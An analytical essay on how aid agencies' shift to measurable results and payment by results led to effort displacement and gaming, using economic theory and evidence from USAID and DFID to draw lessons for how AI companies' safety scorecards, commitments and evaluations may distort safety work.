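# What the aid sector's turn to measurable results teaches about safety metrics at AI labs

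## What does "measuring results" mean in aid and at AI labs?

In results-based management, an organisation's managers choose indicators, set targets for them and report progress against those targets. Many governments in rich countries adopted it during the 1990s, and their foreign-aid agencies followed. Some donors later introduced payment by results, under which a clinic, charity, firm or government receives some or all of its aid only after it has shown a result that both sides agreed on beforehand.

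Companies that develop advanced AI models now face similar demands. Outside groups grade their safety practices, and the companies publish promises about which dangers they will test for. The test results feed into decisions about releasing a model and, increasingly, into legal duties. AI companies have only a few years of experience with this, while aid agencies have worked to measured targets for some thirty years, and economists and evaluators have studied the aid agencies' experience in detail.

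### From public-management reform to payment by results

The pressure on aid agencies to measure results came largely from outside. Binnendijk's *Results Based Management in the Development Co-operation Agencies* (2000) reviewed the experience of seven agencies for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mainly rich countries. It attributed the agencies' new interest in results to government-wide reforms at home, shrinking aid budgets and "aid fatigue", the public's sense that aid programmes achieved little.

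In the United States the main driver of reform was the *Government Performance and Results Act of 1993*. Congress required federal agencies to write strategic plans by September 1997, then to set yearly performance goals in "objective, quantifiable, and measurable form" and report whether they had met them. The act defines an output measure as a count of activity or effort, and an outcome measure as a comparison of what a programme achieved with its intended purpose. If an agency could not sensibly put a goal into numbers, the White House budget office could let it describe a minimally effective programme and a successful one in words, precisely enough for an independent judge to tell which it had. Agencies could also ask for relief from some staffing and spending rules if they accepted responsibility for a specific goal, and aid programmes have used the same kind of exchange.

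The same habits shaped the Millennium Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for cutting poverty, disease and lack of schooling by 2015. Hulme, in *Lessons from the Making of the MDGs* (2010), traces them to a meeting of the OECD's committee of donors in May 1995. Aid budgets were falling, and the committee set up a group to think about the future of aid. The group asked staff to list everything that recent UN summits had declared, and this list became the focus of its work. By then, the donors' own public services routinely drew up lists of targets. The group produced seven goals in 1996. The UN meanwhile produced the Millennium Declaration, which 189 states approved in September 2000, and a task force of experts then combined the two sets of goals, using the donors' version as the base. Nobody has publicly explained why, but Hulme thinks it was because the most powerful parties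 preferred that version and it was already "a short, clear list of measurables".

Ministers and heads of development institutions went further in Paris in March 2005, when they agreed a declaration on making aid more effective. Under the heading "managing for results", the declaration calls for running aid with the intended results in view and using information to make better decisions (OECD, 2005). Recipient countries agreed to track a manageable number of indicators, and donors agreed to link their resources to results, though the declaration didn't specify how. The ministers also set 12 indicators of their own progress, with targets for 2010.

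*Payment by Results in Aid* (Dijkstra, 2023) links the appeal of payment by results, in which donors pay for something already done, to two earlier disappointments. Donors had long given money in return for promised policy reforms, which governments often carried out only cosmetically or not at all. Around 2000, many donors turned to budget support, which a government may spend as it chooses, but they fell out with recipients over matters such as corruption and fair elections, and many had given it up by about 2010.

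Clist (2018), in *Payment by results in international development*, points out that the method spread during and after the 2008 financial crisis, when aid spending held up while other public budgets came under strain, and donors wanted something to show sceptical taxpayers. He thinks the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. This is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't prove it, and the start date depends on the definition. Clist dates the first programme, a World Bank health fund with British and Norwegian money, to 2008, while Dijkstra counts European Union budget support with a performance-linked portion, which began in 1999.

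Britain made the most open commitment to payment by results. In its 2014 strategy, *Sharpening incentives to perform*, the Department for International Development (DFID), now part of the foreign ministry, said it would make the method "business as usual" in contracts with suppliers. It also admitted that few good evaluations yet existed, and proposed to fill the gap partly by using the method more. By 2016, according to Clist, DFID was running 19 programmes with an element of payment by results, worth £2.2 billion in total, and had tied about 30% of that sum to agreed outputs or outcomes. So roughly £660 million depended on results over the several years the programmes ran, while the department had £9.9 billion to spend in 2016 alone. The practice looks far more common if we count every contract that made some payment conditional on a verified result. In the year to September 2013, 71% of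 the service contracts that DFID issued centrally did so.

### The results chain

Aid agencies describe a programme as a chain of steps from money to changes in people's lives. Vaccination is a useful example because most of the steps are easy to picture. The right-hand column of the table follows Binnendijk's 1999 summary.

| Step | In a vaccination programme | Who usually gathers the data |
|---|---|---|
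| Inputs | Money; vaccines bought | Project staff, all the time |
| Activities | Vaccination sessions at clinics | Project staff, all the time |
| Outputs | Children vaccinated | Project staff, through simple and frequent reports |
| Outcomes | Fewer children catching the disease | Small surveys or consultations, perhaps yearly |
| Impact | Deaths avoided | National surveys, censuses and registers, every few years |

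Figures higher up the chain come closer to measuring what people want from a vaccine. They also arrive later, cost more and are harder to attribute to any single programme, since a fall in child deaths may be due as much to cleaner water or a good harvest. Donors often have to rely on partner countries' statistics at this level, and Binnendijk warned that many of those countries had little money or technical capacity to collect them.

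Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines in lower-income countries, reports both children immunised and deaths prevented. Its count of children immunised covers those who received the last recommended dose through routine services and leaves out mass campaigns. Its figure for deaths, "anticipated future deaths prevented", is a projection, because nobody can observe a death that did not happen. By its own totals, Gavi has helped to vaccinate more than 1.2 billion children and prevented more than 20.6 million future deaths.

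A donor government then wants to know how many of those lives its own taxpayers saved. DFID's *Methodology Note Lives Saved* multiplies Gavi's total by Britain's share of Gavi's funding, which was 25.2% when DFID wrote the note. This is a reasonable way to divide credit, but the resulting figure is two steps removed from anything a nurse wrote down, and a reader who sees it in a minister's speech can't tell that.

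### Managing by results and paying by results

An agency can collect figures at every step of the chain without paying anyone for them. Binnendijk distinguished two uses for these figures. Managers may want them to make their own decisions, such as moving staff from a district that is doing well to one that isn't, or may need them to account to parliament and the public. She thought the two aims partly conflicted, and noted that agencies had so far had much more practice producing and publishing figures than using them.

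Payment by results adds a financial penalty. DFID used the term for any programme that pays after agreed results are achieved, while ordinary aid pays up front for planned activities. Anything from a small part of the payment to all of it can depend on results. In Sierra Leone, DFID gave the government up to £15 million in budget support and made £5 million of it depend on about 20 targets. Bad figures in a management system lead to a difficult meeting, but under this kind of contract they can also prevent whoever ran the programme from recovering money already spent on staff and fuel.

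The name of the instrument depends on who receives the payment. In results-based aid, the recipient is a national government. Under one such agreement, DFID paid Rwanda's education ministry according to how many pupils sat key examinations, and deliberately let the ministry decide how to raise the number. In results-based financing, the recipient is a service provider, which may be a clinic, a charity, a firm or an individual worker. DFID's scheme in northern Uganda paid individual health facilities for improvements in maternal and child health, but supplied essential medicines and small start-up grants beforehand because it judged that the facilities could not manage without them. In the health sector, results-based financing is often called performance-based financing and comes as a package of bonuses, local control of budgets and closer supervision.

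Perakis and Savedoff (2015), in *Does Results-Based Aid Change Anything?*, found no widely accepted vocabulary for these categories. They studied only agreements that pay governments for outcomes or close proxies for them, such as 12-year-olds who can read, and excluded those that pay for teacher training or a new law. Some large funds pay governments, charities and companies, so they fit neither category. In a newer variant, the development impact bond, private investors provide the money and the donor repays them if the program achieves the agreed results.

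Economists describe all these contracts as a relationship between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. The principal, usually the donor, cannot fully observe the agent's effort. Paying for the result is meant to remove the need to observe it.

### The case for measurement

The people who promoted targets had a serious complaint. When a donor pays in advance for training courses and vehicles, it carries nearly all the risk of failure, yet it can report success as soon as the courses have been held and the vehicles delivered. Taxpayers and the people the programme is supposed to help deserve to know more than what was bought.

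Those people are in an unusually weak position. A customer who gets bad service can go elsewhere, and a voter can help vote out a local council. A mother who walks to a rural clinic and finds no vaccine has no practical way to tell the foreign taxpayer who paid for it. In his foreword to Dijkstra's review, Jan Pettersson of Sweden's Expert Group for Aid Studies writes that the party paying for aid does not really know how well the contractor performs, and that feedback from the people it is meant to help is often hard to get. A trustworthy count of vaccinated children provides some of that missing information.

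Measurement may also change what officials focus on, even when the payments are small. Perakis and Savedoff concluded from four cases that most results-based aid served in practice to draw politicians' and managers' attention to outcomes, and relied little on money to change a government's priorities. DFID gave an example from Rwanda, where the press had long published league tables of examination passes by district. After the agreement began, the press also reported the share of registered pupils who sat the exams, and a public discussion of why children drop out followed. This is a donor's early report on its own programme, so it deserves some caution, but the mechanism is believable.

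Paying for results also gives recipients freedom over methods. A donor that pays for literate children doesn't need to dictate the textbook. Under the most ambitious version, "cash on delivery", donors would stop monitoring inputs altogether, pay for each unit of progress, have a third party check the figures, and publish the contract and the results. Dijkstra objects that paying for results gives a government more freedom than a conventional project does, but no more than budget support, which already lets it spend as it likes. She adds that where donor and recipient want the same thing from the start, tying money to an indicator may only add cost and risk.

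DFID conceded part of this, advising against the method where nobody could identify a measurable indicator or where checking it would cost too much. The defence of measurement is therefore conditional. It depends heavily on whether the indicator still tracks the goal once people have a reason to raise it, and according to Goodhart's law it often won't.

### Three kinds of AI safety metric

AI developers know far more about their own work than the public, who would be harmed if it failed, much as an aid contractor knows more than a distant donor. Their safety work is also hard to measure for the same reason vaccination is, because the final result they want is harm that never happens. Gavi can at least base its projections on diseases with known death rates. No comparable record exists for the worst accidents an AI model might cause, so most safety metrics measure earlier steps, namely policies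 written and tests run.

An outside scorecard is a published grading or ranking of companies on their safety practices. The outside body, often a non-profit, chooses the criteria and weights, while the companies supply much of the evidence through their published documents and questionnaire answers. The grade affects a company's reputation with customers, recruits, investors and legislators, but no payment depends on it. An undeserved grade either leads the public to trust a company it shouldn't or denies a careful company some of the credit it has earned.

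Public commitments are promises that a company makes about its own conduct, alone or jointly with others. The main form is the frontier safety framework, a published policy on which risks the company tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. The company usually writes the standard, reports on whether it has kept to it and can revise it later. The donors in Paris also wrote their own indicators, but together with the governments that received their aid. An AI company's empty promise harms the people who relied on it, and possibly competitors who kept a similar promise at some expense.

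Safety evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it could guide a novice through the hard steps of making a biological weapon or whether it deceives the people supervising it. Company staff design and run many of them, sometimes alongside government institutes or independent testers, and the company normally publishes the results. Under evaluation-driven governance, those results help to determine whether a model goes on sale, with which safeguards, and which legal duties apply to its developer. Of the three metrics, this one is closest to payment by results, because a reassuring score can lead to revenue. A false alarm loses the company sales and keeps a useful product from its customers, while a missed danger can hurt people who have never used the model.

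## Why can a measure stop tracking its goal once it is rewarded?

Managers usually pick a measure because it has risen and fallen with the goal in the past. But nobody had much reason then to raise the measure for its own sake, and the relationship may not hold once people are rewarded for raising it.

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed this in monetary policy. In the 1970s central banks set targets for the growth of the money supply because some measures of it had been useful guides to the wider economy. Those relationships then weakened. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some of the weakening, but Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's Law* (2018) that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he made the humorous, throwaway remark that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure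 is placed upon it" for purposes of control.

Most people now quote a blunter version, in which a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The warning is useful, but a donor can't use it to work out how large a reward is too large or why some targets work well. To answer those questions, we need a model of how people respond to rewards.

### Two tasks and one score

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why many employees were on fixed wages when standard economic theory implied that employers should tie pay to performance far more often. They argued that most jobs contain several tasks, so a bonus affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work. One of their examples was a dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to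 neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to speak and write well.

In a simple form of the model, an agent has one task that produces a score and another that doesn't. The agent cares how many hours they work in total, but not which task fills them. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assumed that people like working up to a point, so they will do some work without a bonus. On a fixed wage, the agent works those hours and is willing to divide them as the employer asks. If the employer offers even a tiny bonus for the score, the agent spends every hour on the measured task, because only that task earns extra money. If the whole job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage and no bonus.

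This result holds even for employees who don't mind risk, whereas the usual argument against performance pay is that employees dislike it. Holmstrom and Milgrom used the result to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and very disruptive. A homeowner can measure the completion date but not the builder's attention to detail. Commercial clients, who can specify and check quality more easily, often do offer such bonuses.

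### A worked illustration

Many staff care about their work and wouldn't abandon half of it for a tiny bonus. The following example uses invented numbers and takes this into account.

Suppose staff have 10 hours to divide between a task that somebody counts, which gets x hours, and a task that nobody counts, which gets y hours. The true value of their work is x times y, so either task is worthless without the other. Without a bonus, motivated staff maximise xy by spending 5 hours on each task, for a value of 25. If their employer then adds a bonus of b for each hour spent on the counted task, they maximise xy + bx instead. Since y is 10 − x, this equals x(10 − x) + bx, which peaks at x = 5 + b/2.

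| Staff | Bonus (b) | Measured hours (x), which are also the score | Unmeasured hours (y) | True value (xy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated | 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Motivated | 2 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Motivated | 6 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Motivated | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Idle, before a bonus | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Idle, after a bonus | Enough to fill the day | 8 | 2 | 16 |

A small bonus does little harm to the work of motivated staff, but a bonus as large as 10 reduces its value to zero. The score doubles at that level, so a manager who looked only at the score would think the bonus had been a great success.

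The last two rows show the opposite case. These staff worked only 4 of their 10 hours without a bonus, and they work all 10 with one. All of the extra time goes to the measured task, but they spend as long as before on the unmeasured one, and the value of their work rises from 4 to 16.

At a bonus of 6, the idle staff and the motivated staff end up with the same score, 8, and the same value, 16. An inspector who arrives afterwards can't tell from these figures whether the bonus has destroyed 9 units of value or created 12. She would have to know how the staff spent their time before the bonus began.

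Holmstrom and Milgrom derived a general formula for the best bonus when one of two tasks can't be measured. With the symbols simplified, it is:

b = (B₁ − dB₂) / (1 + rσ²k)

Here B₁ is the value of a little more measured work, B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work, and d is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. In the denominator, r is the agent's dislike of risk, σ² is the amount of luck in the score, and k reflects how quickly extra measured work becomes a burden.

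The numerator matters most for aid. When the motivated staff split their time 5/5, one more hour on either task adds 5 but takes an hour from the other. The numerator is then 5 − 5, so the best bonus is zero. The idle staff have spare hours, so d is zero and a bonus is worth paying. If doing one task makes the other easier, d is negative and the best bonus is even larger. For example, a teacher may find that pupils who read fluently are easier to teach to think.

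An employer who can't measure the second task can still protect it indirectly, by weakening the reward for the task that competes with it. Holmström stresses this method in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016). The employer can also divide the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to someone with weak ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) warned that dividing the work isn't always possible, because the same worker may always be able to trade care for speed.

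The evidence for the theory is uneven. Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed to fast-food chains, where people who ran a restaurant as a franchise kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive. This fits the model, since franchisees own the business and so have reason to look after its long-term value. The evidence is weaker for the part of the theory about risk. Economists usually test it by checking whether incentive pay is lower in more uncertain conditions, and *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) finds little support for this in the data. Displacement doesn't depend on that part, because it can occur among people who are indifferent to risk.

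### Four ways in which a score and its goal come apart

The multitask model describes people moving effort from one useful task to another. Scores also mislead for other reasons, which call for different remedies.

Some measures are poor proxies from the start. In Ethiopia, DFID agreed to pay for additional pupils who sat an exam and additional pupils who passed it, hoping the payment for passes would raise standards. Clist (2016), in *Payment By Results In Development Aid*, points out that a fixed proportion of those who sat the exam always passed. The only way to get more passes was therefore to enter more pupils, however well the schools taught.

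A proxy can also be sound within limits that nobody notices until people begin to rely on it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this happens. In "regressional" failure, picking the highest scorers also favors the lucky ones, so the winners are on average less good than they look. Every imperfect measure has this flaw. In "extremal" failure, the relationship between the measure and the goal holds over the ordinary range but breaks down beyond it, much as a wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limits.

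"Causal" failure occurs when someone changes the measured value without changing its underlying cause. Clist and Dercon (2014), in *12 Principles for Payment By Results (PbR) In International Development*, give the example of teachers who are often absent. Absence tends to go with low motivation, and the pupils of poorly motivated teachers learn little. Punishing absence may bring these teachers back to the classroom without making them any more motivated. In Manheim and Garrabrant's remaining category, "adversarial" failure, people respond to the measure in pursuit of their own aims. This category includes both effort displacement and gaming.

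Effort displacement can happen even when everyone is honest and every figure is true. Suppose a donor wants an educated workforce and pays a government for each child who completes primary school. Better teaching would help, but it is expensive and takes years to affect completion rates. Discouraging pupils from dropping out is quicker and raises the figure by more. Both are worth doing, but the government now has a reason to neglect teaching, and Clist notes that learning may suffer if disruptive pupils stay in class. He and Dercon call this distortion. They consider it a greater concern than gaming because it is more widespread, though gaming gets more attention because people find it morally objectionable.

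Gaming a measure raises the score without serving the measure's purpose. The manufacturer Lincoln Electric once paid its secretaries by the keystroke, but stopped when it found them spending their lunch breaks tapping a single key. Holmström describes a costlier case at the American bank Wells Fargo, which measured its branch managers' performance daily and kept raising their sales goals until some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The empty accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties and lost much of its reputation. If real work and gaming raise a score equally, a larger bonus brings more of both, so the best bonus in Holmström's model is less than the full value of the work.

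A reward can also weaken people's willingness to do something for its own sake. The economists Gneezy and Rustichini, whose work Clist cites, studied Israeli day-care centres that introduced small fines for parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they stopped seeing lateness as unfair to the staff and began to see it as something they had paid for.

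In the illustration, this would mean that staff attach less weight to xy. If they care half as much as before, they will drop the unmeasured task for a bonus of 5 instead of 10. Clist and Dercon add that motivation lost in this way may not return after the reward ends. But most of this evidence comes from individuals, and a ministry or a company may react differently.

### The measure, the agent and the principal

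Clist groups the conditions for successful payment by results under the measure, the agent who is paid and the principal who pays. He puts most weight on the measure. The mix of actions that raises the measure should be the same mix that serves the goal, and this must remain true after the donor starts paying for it, so a strong past correlation isn't enough. He cites Courty and Marschke, whose test found that measures tracked the goal less closely once they were rewarded.

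The agent needs a reasonable chance of affecting the result and must be able to bear the risk of failure. A charity with an even chance of receiving $10 million will usually value that chance at less than $5 million, because it must pay for the work first and bad luck could leave it with nothing. Small organisations tend to discount such offers the most. Several groups considered bidding for work under the Girls' Education Challenge, a British-funded programme, but pulled out when they understood the terms. But people feel losses more keenly than equal gains, so Clist thinks putting even 5% of a budget at risk could change behaviour considerably.

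Payment by results adds little when a charity already shares the donor's aims, but a charity that doesn't care about the goal at all has less reason to resist displacement and gaming. Clist concludes that the right amount of motivation lies somewhere in between, which must be very hard for a donor to judge from a distance.

Finally, the principal has to be willing to withhold the money. Donors have often paid governments that failed to meet their conditions. A donor may even follow the contract but send the unpaid money to the same recipient by another route. Short contracts also encourage displacement, even if the donor doesn't intend it, because a campaign to reduce dropout can show results within two or three years, while better teaching may not.

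Clist therefore thinks that payment by results beats ordinary aid in a relatively small range of cases. He also discusses leaving the measure vague. If a government knows that future aid depends on how well it governs, but not which indicator the donor will consult, it has little reason to work on any single indicator. This approach relies heavily on the donor's judgment and gives up the clear contract that attracted many people to payment by results.

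### Dijkstra's three trade-offs

Even a donor who accepts all this has to choose an indicator, and Dijkstra identifies three trade-offs in the choice.

Donors face a tradeoff between indicators that the recipient can control and indicators that are close to the final goal. The number of teachers trained depends mostly on the recipient's own work, but teachers can attend a course and teach no better. Literacy is much closer to what the donor wants, but it may change more because of family incomes or luck than because of the recipient's work. The donor may then pay recipients who were lucky and withhold payment from others who worked hard.

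Donors also have to choose between predictable payments and real incentives. They like to spend their budgets on schedule, so they tend to pick targets the recipient will almost certainly meet, and such targets do little to improve performance. The last trade-off is over the size of the reward, since a sum large enough to change what people do is also large enough to tempt them to distort the figures.

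Dijkstra argues that these problems are worst where many steps separate the work from the final result. They are probably worse in education than in health, since the link between enrolling in school and learning to read is weaker than the link between giving birth in a clinic and surviving. Water and energy projects involve few steps, because a working connection is already most of what the donor wants. The pressure to keep paying also depends on who receives the money. It is strong when a donor government and a poor country rely on each other, and absent when the recipient is a commercial firm.

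### What the theory predicts

The multitask model can fit almost any result after the event. If unmeasured work falls, the tasks must have been competing for time, and if it rises, they must have helped each other. The theory is testable only if researchers establish beforehand whether staff had time to spare and whether the tasks compete. On that basis, it yields several predictions that could turn out to be wrong:

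- Rewarded scores should improve more than other evidence about the same goal, and the gap should widen as the stakes rise. Testing this requires figures that no payment or decision depends on, which is why Clist and Dercon advise caution about any success that appears only in the rewarded measure.
- Unmeasured work should shrink where staff were already busy and the same people do both tasks. It should hold up where they had spare time, or where a separate team does it.
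- Harm should grow faster than the reward. In the illustration, motivated staff lose 1 unit of value at a bonus of 2 and 4 units at a bonus of 4, so low stakes should be fairly safe.
- Displacement should occur even where no money changes hands. Holmström argues that people who want promotion or approval favour visible tasks in much the same way as people who want a bonus. If so, a published safety grade could have this effect on an AI company.
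- Short contracts should favour quick gains, some of which will fade when the contract ends.
- If rewards erode motivation, performance should fall below its original level after they stop. If they don't, it should simply return to where it was.

Incentives should help most where people were doing too little, the measure is close to the result, and it is hard to raise the measure without doing the job. Paying a firm for each poor household it connects to clean water meets most of these conditions. The firm had no commercial reason to serve those households, and an inspector can check a connection by turning on the tap.

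The same reasoning applies to AI companies. If a company did almost no safety testing, it would resemble the idle staff, and even a crude score might improve its work. But a company with a small, overstretched team of careful researchers would resemble the motivated staff and could lose a good deal by trying to raise the same score.

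## Did aid agencies shift toward work they could count?

Natsios (2010), in *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development*, argued that the more precisely an aid programme can be measured, the less it does to transform a poor country. He had headed the US Agency for International Development (USAID), then the main American aid agency, from 2001 to January 2006. He saw things there that outsiders couldn't, but he was also defending his former agency against officials he had fought.

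Natsios divided USAID's work into delivering goods and services, building local institutions, and persuading governments to change their policies. A contractor can vaccinate a district's children and count them as it goes. Helping a health ministry vaccinate them itself takes far longer, depends on local politicians, and can fail for reasons outside USAID's control. He thought the agency was neglecting institutions and policy because it couldn't produce quick figures for them.

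His own examples suggest that how soon results appeared mattered as much as whether they could be measured. When USAID began helping to build a network of clinics in Afghanistan after 2001, his staff warned him that measurable results would take at least six or seven years. By 2008 the death rate among children under five had fallen by 26%, a measurable success that came far too late for an annual report. University researchers studied 20 years of USAID's democracy programmes and found that the spending had made countries more democratic, often after a delay of several years.

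### Where the money and the time went

Natsios blamed the "counter-bureaucracy", the political scientist William Gormley's name for government offices that monitor other government offices. USAID answered to an inspector general, the White House budget office, Congress's auditors and several congressional committees. Brian Atwood, who ran USAID from 1993 to 1998, recalled that the inspector general wanted staff to set and measure goals every six months, although some programmes needed five to ten years. In 2006 a new State Department office introduced 400 standard indicators, and by 2010 there were 1,100.

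Over the same period, the share of the American foreign-aid budget spent on health programmes rose from about 6% in 1995 to nearly 30% in 2008. Programmes for the rule of law and good governance received 8% in 2009, or 4% excluding Iraq and Afghanistan. These figures fit Natsios's claim, but they don't show how much of the change was due to measurement. AIDS was killing millions of people in Africa, and in 2003 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $15 billion over five years for an emergency AIDS programme, PEPFAR. Natsios himself points out that health aid is popular and has no organised opposition.

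He considered scholarships for officials and civic leaders from poor countries perhaps the most transformational programme USAID had ever run. He puts the number at 17,000 to 18,000 in the 1980s and fewer than 1,000 a year by 2010, and he blames demands for more controls and quick, measurable outcomes. His essay doesn't make clear whether the first figure is for one year or the whole decade. If it covers the decade, the number fell much less, from about 1,750 a year to under 1,000.

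Natsios's most convincing example is a decision he made himself. In 2005 Bush announced a $1.2 billion programme against malaria. Natsios told the White House that he would make it as centralised, standardised and measurable as PEPFAR if USAID could control it, and he signed a memo setting aside the agency's traditional practice. He had no reason to invent this, since it shows him doing what he criticises. The example is weaker evidence of harm, because he also credits the programme with substantially reducing malaria. He complained that neither programme was building local institutions that could carry on if the American money stopped.

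Reporting also took up staff time. Ken Schofield, a former senior USAID official, told Natsios that reporting and budgeting dominated almost eight months of every year in the field. But by his breakdown, staff spent only two of those months reviewing past performance. They spent the rest on budget requests, plans, contracts and grants, many of which any public agency has to prepare. Schofield also estimated that USAID had hired at least a third of its officers for compliance work. That group includes accountants and lawyers, who mostly check that money has gone where it should. An agency would need them even without results targets.

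USAID's staff resembled the busy, motivated workers for whom the multitask model predicts displacement. The agency's permanent American workforce fell from 4,058 in 1980 to 2,200 in 2001, and its spending then more than doubled, so any extra time spent on reports probably came out of other work. But the staff cuts could also explain a shift toward countable work. By 2001 the agency had only 6 engineers and 16 agriculture experts, so it might have retreated from difficult projects even without indicators. Natsios attributes the cuts partly to the results act of 1993, but that act required plans, goals and reports, not staff cuts. President Clinton's separate campaign to shrink the federal workforce seems a more likely cause.

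### Nine agencies compared

One former official can't show what USAID would have done with lighter reporting duties. In *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, Dan Honig (2018) looked for an answer by comparing agencies whose politicians allow them different amounts of freedom. From a database of more than 14,000 projects, he analysed 9,312 that nine agencies had carried out in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013.

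Agency staff, the agency's own evaluation unit or a hired evaluator had rated each project's overall success. Honig converted these ratings to a scale from 1 to 6, and the average was 4.3. To measure unpredictability, he used a yearly index of each country's state fragility, which runs from 0 to 25.

Honig scored the agencies' autonomy from 0 to 1, using surveys that monitored the 2005 Paris Declaration. Two of the score's five components are meant to show how secure an agency is at home: whether recipients may spend its aid on goods from any country, and whether it pays out what it said it would. The other three show how readily it gives up control to recipient governments, for example by using their accounting and purchasing systems. Honig also asked 28 aid specialists how much freedom each agency's local offices had, and their answers agreed fairly well with his score (correlation 0.73).

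He couldn't conclude that one agency did better than another, since a 4 from a German development bank may not mean the same as a 4 from the World Bank. He asked instead how far each agency's ratings fell between stable countries and fragile ones. In his simplest model, each extra point of fragility changes the expected rating by:

−0.170 + (0.205 × autonomy)

Ratings fall as fragility rises for every agency in the sample, but they fall less for agencies with more autonomy. Autonomy scores range from 0.56 for the European Commission to 0.80 for DFID. The table shows how far ratings would fall for a ten-point rise in fragility, the difference between Armenia and Nigeria in 2014. The first row is Honig's own illustration, and the other two follow from his stricter models.

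| What the model allows for | Expected fall at the lowest autonomy | Expected fall at the highest autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between agencies | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Differences between agencies and between countries | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Differences between agencies, countries and sectors | 0.27 | 0.01 |

Half a point is a large difference, since the standard deviation of all the ratings is only 1.1. In the strictest model, the difference is roughly half as large and is significant only at the 10% level.

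The theory predicts that control should do the most damage where results are hard to check. In the lecture *Navigation by Judgment*, Honig (2019) reported splitting the projects by sector and finding that, as predicted, the benefit of autonomy in fragile countries came mainly from sectors where outsiders struggle to verify results.

### Weak points in the comparison

An agency that fears its critics has a reason to rate its own projects generously. This doesn't affect Honig's result if the agency is equally generous everywhere, because he compares each agency only with itself. It would affect the result if staff at the more autonomous agencies were especially lenient in chaotic countries, where nobody could check, so Honig controlled for who did the rating. The result barely changed. He also read the archived papers of about a dozen World Bank projects and rated them himself without knowing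 the official scores. His ratings were never more than one point from the official ones, which is reassuring, though the sample is small and comes from a single agency.

Autonomous agencies might also look good because they choose easier work. Honig checked for this and found no sign that they were more or less likely to run projects in particular sectors of fragile countries.

The harder problem is that nobody assigned autonomy to agencies at random, and there are only nine of them. When Honig analysed each one separately, DFID's ratings hardly fell in fragile countries. Across the other eight, the correlation between autonomy and the change in ratings is about −0.1, so more autonomy didn't go with a smaller fall. Ratings fell fastest at the Asian Development Bank, which had the third-highest autonomy of the nine, and fairly slowly at the European Commission, which had the least. This rough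 check gives the smallest agency as much weight as the World Bank and doesn't overturn Honig's result. But it suggests that much of the evidence comes from DFID, which may have coped well with fragile countries for other reasons.

Good staff might be one such reason. *Choices, choices*, a blog post from the International Growth Centre, objects that the case for autonomy assumes motivated employees, and recommends better hiring. Honig accepts that field staff can make bad decisions or pursue their own interests. He argues only that in some places their mistakes do less harm than tight control.

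Honig's score measures an agency's political security and willingness to give up control, not how much it counts. He relies on his theory and interviews to link those traits to targets and indicators. His regressions also include none of the ten agencies with the lowest scores. The United States ranked 30th of the 33 he scored, so the agency Natsios described is missing.

### Two agencies with the same goal

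Honig's case studies include a comparison of USAID and DFID projects in Liberia and South Africa. In each country he chose health work and efforts to strengthen government, and more than 135 people contributed information.

In South Africa in the 2000s, both agencies wanted local councils to manage their money and services better. USAID mostly sent trainers, who held sessions on fixed topics and recorded how many people came. DFID placed advisers in councils for two or three years and let them set the goals they would report on. Staff on the USAID project told Honig that the training achieved little. One trainer said that council employees sometimes told them they had other priorities and no time. The attendance figures were accurate, and staff kept pursuing them because they had a target to meet.

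DFID's project had limited success, but Honig judged it substantially more successful because council employees and project staff both reported that the advisers had changed some of the ways councils worked. Measurement may not be the only reason for the difference. An adviser who stays for two years gives a council much more help than a visiting trainer, and probably costs more. In addition, Honig conducted his interviews in 2013, when people already knew how the projects had turned out.

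The interviews are more useful for explaining why USAID chose something it could count. Across the South African interviews, people mentioned Congress 13 times and Parliament once, and the one mention of Parliament was to contrast DFID with USAID. One official said USAID had been "under siege" for more than thirty years. Another said that few of her colleagues learned much about life outside the embassy, because they had no way to use what they learned. A 2016 OECD review, which Honig cites, found that USAID's need for approval from Washington limited its flexibility. It also found that the agency had recently cut its standard indicators from 500 to about 200, so the number of indicators doesn't always go up.

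USAID did better than DFID in one of the four comparisons. Devpolicy's *A new perspective on aid delivery* (2018), a review of Honig's book, describes how both agencies tried to stop South African mothers from passing HIV to their babies. USAID concentrated on delivering antiretroviral drugs and counting the results, and was highly successful. DFID took a more open-ended approach and failed because it didn't focus on this simple task. The economist Lant Pritchett, also reviewing the book, compares vaccination to delivering the mail, a routine job that large organisations can manage by numbers. Giving mothers the right drugs at the right time seems to be the same kind of job, unlike teaching a council to balance its books.

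After presenting his book at several agencies, Honig (2020) concluded in *Managing Better* that staff from field offices to senior management already understood the tension between reporting and performance. He spoke with people who had come to hear him or agreed to meet him, so we can't infer how common the view is. But the conversations make it less likely that agencies keep counting because nobody has noticed the problem.

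### Did the numbers protect aid budgets?

If staff know that some figures are of little use, politics may explain why they collect them. Honig argues that agencies with insecure budgets gather numbers to look legitimate to the politicians who fund them. Dijkstra similarly concluded that payment by results in health and education owed more to donors' need to "show results" than to concern for effectiveness.

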